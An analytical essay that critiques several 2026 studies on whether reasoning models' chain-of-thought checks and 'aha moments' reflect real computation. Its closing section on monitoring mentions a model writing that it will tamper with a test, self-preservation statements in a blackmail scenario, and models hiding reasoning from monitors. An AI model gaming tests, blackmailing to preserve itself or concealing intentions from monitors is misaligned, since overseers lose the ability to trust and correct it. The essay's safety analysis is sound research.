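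They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems. Their mismatch measure compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy change along the chain. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. Forced answering gave almost the same contrast, so the result doesn't depend on the probe. For GPT-OSS-120B the measure was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so a substantial mismatch remained on the harder questions.

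Some mismatch on easy questions is unavoidable. A model that can answer at once still has to write something first, and the researchers told the monitor not to answer until the text showed a preference. A model that discusses all four options before choosing will therefore look performative, even if it is only going through them methodically.

In one of the paper's examples, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and that confidence never changed. The chain made the model look much less sure than it was.

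Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. Together, these "inflection points" roughly correspond to aha moments. On MMLU, R1 produced 2.0 of them per 100 steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5 in the rest. The figures for GPT-OSS were 5.3 and 9.6.

The claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts is too strong. Inflection points were about twice as common in the less confident responses as in those where the probe was confident throughout, and the published rates imply that roughly 15% of R1's inflection points came in the confident group. A response counted as less confident if the probe's confidence was below 90% at any point, so even the responses in that group need not contain a large shift.

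The evidence is weaker still on whether an aha moment coincides with a change in the model's belief. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the main text reports inflection points before the jumps, while an appendix also reports them after jumps on MMLU. Changing the size of the jump or the number of steps altered the results considerably.

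Boppana and colleagues conclude that aha moments mostly reflect real uncertainty. This contradicts the first version of "Can Aha Moments Be Fake?", which described low-scoring checks as steps that the model does not perform internally. That version also challenged the idea that reasoning is more faithful on harder problems. The challenge was later dropped, and R1's results count against it.

The measurements are compatible. In the two models that Zhao and colleagues reported, only 12% and 21% of the aha moments fell below their cutoff, so most could reflect real uncertainty. Even those below it could be accurate reports. Suppose a model's internal answer changes from 44 to 46, and it then writes, "Wait, that should be 46." The sentence is true, but it scores near zero if the model would have answered 46 without it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes the general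 point that earlier reasoning inside the model may produce both the text and the answer, in which case the text can be accurate without affecting the answer.

R1 on MMLU fits this picture, because the reconsiderations tended to follow the internal change. But in another of the paper's examples, about Python syntax, the two happened together. R1 was leaning towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, then wrote at step 38 that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point. Without an intervention on that step, we can't tell whether writing the sentence caused the change or only recorded it.

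### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a cheaper method that needs no access to a model's internals. They asked 16 models to think step by step, split each response into sentences, and asked the model for its answer again with one sentence missing. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the answer this way. Their score for a model on a task is:

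Score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Sufficiency counts against the reasoning in Basu and Chakraborty's score but in its favor in the TTS. In the earlier invented example, the model writes the check "27 + 13 + 6 = 46" after it has already reached 46. Deleting the check changes nothing, and showing it alone gives the right answer, so it lowers Basu and Chakraborty's score on both counts. Yet its TTS is 0.305, far above the cutoff for decorative steps. Basu and Chakraborty reward chains in which every step is necessary, while Zhao and colleagues also give credit to a redundant step that can produce the answer.

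Basu and Chakraborty argue that backup routes to an answer cannot explain their low necessity scores. They reason that if a model has k independent routes, necessity is at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on a sentiment task would imply at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality implies at most 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

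On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5%, while Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 had 1.4%, even though reasoning raised Kimi's accuracy from 2% to 96%. The researchers say that o4-mini reasons genuinely and that Kimi uses its steps as interchangeable "scaffolding".

Both results may come partly from answers that the researchers' software could not read. On the sentiment task, which has only two possible answers, o4-mini recovered its own answer from the review and a single sentence of reasoning 1.6% of the time, while guessing would have succeeded about half the time. An empty or unreadable reply would count as a changed answer in the necessity test and as a failure in the sufficiency test, which together would produce a nearly perfect score. The GSM8K figures for o4-mini have the same pattern, with a sufficiency of 1.7%.

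Kimi's 94-point gain has a similar problem. When told to answer without reasoning, Kimi scored 3% on the two-way sentiment task. Basu and Chakraborty tried three stricter formats, got 0% each time, and concluded that the model cannot answer correctly without its steps. But random guessing should be right about half the time, so Kimi probably gave no readable answer.

Kimi also recovered its GSM8K answer from a single sentence 90.9% of the time. Few sentences in a word problem's solution contain enough information to give the answer, but the test prompts repeat the question, so the model could have solved the problem again. Low necessity on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how the model used its first explanation.

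The study also probably tested a different kind of text from the one Zhao and colleagues scored. Some of the models, including o4-mini, reason in a hidden chain of thought before writing their visible response. Basu and Chakraborty split up the responses they got through the companies' interfaces, and don't say that these included hidden reasoning. The responses were also short, averaging 5.5 sentences for Kimi on GSM8K. For models with hidden reasoning, the results most likely describe the explanation shown to the user. If that explanation was written after the model had worked out the answer, the answer could be completely independent of it, even if it depended on the hidden reasoning.

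### How often checks find mistakes

Another approach is to leave the chain alone and count how often a model reconsiders. The result depends heavily on the definition of reconsidering. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted only cases in which the model abandoned one strategy for another, as judged by GPT-4o. They found such a shift in only 6.31% of more than a million chains, mostly from small models they had trained themselves. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) counted any point at which a model questions an earlier step. They found an average of 19.1 such local checks per chain, plus 6.1 checks of the final answer.

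Most rechecks find no errors. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps that four open models wrote when solving competition mathematics problems. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. This figure is uncertain, because GPT-5 labeled about 30% of rechecks as correcting something in a separate set of 10,000 built for a later experiment. That set came from different problems and left out unclear cases, but the gap is still large.

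The checks that do lead to a correction seem worthwhile. Lee and colleagues found that when a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps led to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. Another model judged which steps were correct and which depended on which, so these figures describe the written reasoning and don't show that the corrections caused the better answers.

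Abandoning a whole strategy is a worse sign. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model, math chains in which the model changed strategy were correct 14.4% of the time, against 32.7% for those without a shift. This is partly because hard problems cause more shifts, but a gap of about eight percentage points remained after the researchers accounted for the problem. (Their pooled figures, 2.57% and 16.44%, differ by a larger ratio mainly because they include sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved.) Even on the same problem, a model may change strategy because it has started badly, so the shift itself may not cause the wrong answer.

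The researchers also prompted the model to reconsider each problem and try again, and its accuracy on math rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. They did not compare this with a second attempt without the prompt, so the extra attempt alone may explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that reconsidering can help.

Whenever a classifier detected that a model was starting to recheck its reasoning, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence telling it that no further checking was needed. This shortened the reasoning by 11–13% and reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When they blocked only the rechecks that looked unnecessary based on similar past cases, average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. Many rechecks therefore seem unnecessary, but some seem to improve accuracy, unless the drop occurred because the inserted sentences confused the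 models.

A check can be real even if it only confirms the result. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it. To call the second addition fake, we would need to know that the person would have ignored a different total, and we can't learn that by counting confirmations.

### Redundant, unused or misleading?

A step is redundant if the model would have given the same answer without it. There is good evidence that models write redundant steps, at least on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of its steps. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its performance on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

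Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, came to a similar conclusion with nine open models. They used activations to estimate when each model had settled on the right answer, then replaced the text of later steps that seemed to have no effect. This changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

A step is unused if the model did not draw on it at all. Calling a step unused is a stronger claim than calling it unnecessary, because a model can use a step it could have done without. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) makes a related distinction by measuring faithfulness and efficiency separately. If a model actually follows a detour that contributes nothing to its answer, the chain is inefficient but can be fully faithful.

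The sufficiency test in the TTS is the most direct attempt to tell unused steps from redundant ones. A step can also score low because the rest of the context outweighed it, or because the model's answer was already near-certain. The evidence therefore suggests that some aha moments are unused, but doesn't establish how many.

A step is misleading if it gives a reader a false belief, for example about why the model chose its answer. The evidence that steps mislead is the weakest, because neither the TTS nor the deletion and revision studies measured what readers came to believe. The clearest example is R1's claim that it needed to recall a term, which misrepresents only the model's confidence.

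Lee and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that a reader who traces an argument through the text may get the underlying computation wrong. They compared the links a reader would see between steps with an existing measure, which blocks the model's attention to a step to estimate how much that step affects later ones. The measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the steps nearest to it. But distance between steps adds a lot of noise to such measures, so the poor match may be due as much to the measure as to the text.

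### What this means for monitoring

Zhao and colleagues worry that a monitor may be reading steps that the model does not use. How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. If an auditor wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, an unused step is a bad explanation, even if it sounds sensible. But an unused step can still help catch a model planning something harmful. If a coding model writes that it will tamper with a test, that is worth investigating even if deleting the sentence would not change what the model does next.

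In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, for example, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, so it would be a mistake to use them to explain the blackmail. But a monitor that flagged them could still have given a useful warning.

Expressions of doubt can be informative in the same way. Lee and colleagues found that steps the reasoning models later approved were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they later rejected. A monitor can use a model's comments on its own steps to find likely mistakes without knowing whether those comments affected the answer.

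Most of the TTS results also come from mathematics problems, where a model has no incentive to conceal anything. Repeating the calculation of an octagon's side wastes tokens, but it is little evidence of whether a model would leave out a harmful intention. Low scores on these problems are therefore not evidence of concealment, and a model with high scores might still hide its reasoning if it had an incentive to.

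*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that chains are most reliable where monitoring matters most. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, so the important steps have to appear in the text. On this view, decorative steps on easy problems are not much of a concern, since the model could have solved those problems without them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) relies on a similar argument but calls the opportunity for monitoring fragile, because changes in how companies train models could remove it.

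R1's results support the argument, because the mismatch between its activations and its text almost disappeared on GPQA. The remaining mismatch in GPT-OSS-120B is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues report a more direct counterexample. They checked whether a model's activations and its text pointed to the right answer at the same time, and the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark).

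That correlation is weak evidence against the argument. It depends heavily on one planning benchmark, ProsQA, and is no longer statistically significant when calculated from ranks. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the agreement measure is 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. Such jumps look more like a quirk of the measurement than a difference in how the models reason. Even if a model does settle on an answer before stating it, the text may still include the steps that led there.

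Whether the model used a step matters most to a monitor when the step is reassuring. "I'll change the test so that it passes" is a warning whether or not it affects the outcome, but "Wait, let me double-check that this is safe" is reassuring only if the check could have changed what the model did. Aha moments are mostly reassuring steps, so a monitor should not trust an answer more just because the chain of thought describes a check. It also should not skip steps with a low TTS, because one of them might contain a warning. Researchers could measure that risk by removing the low-scoring steps from records of known misbehavior and counting how many cases a monitor then misses.
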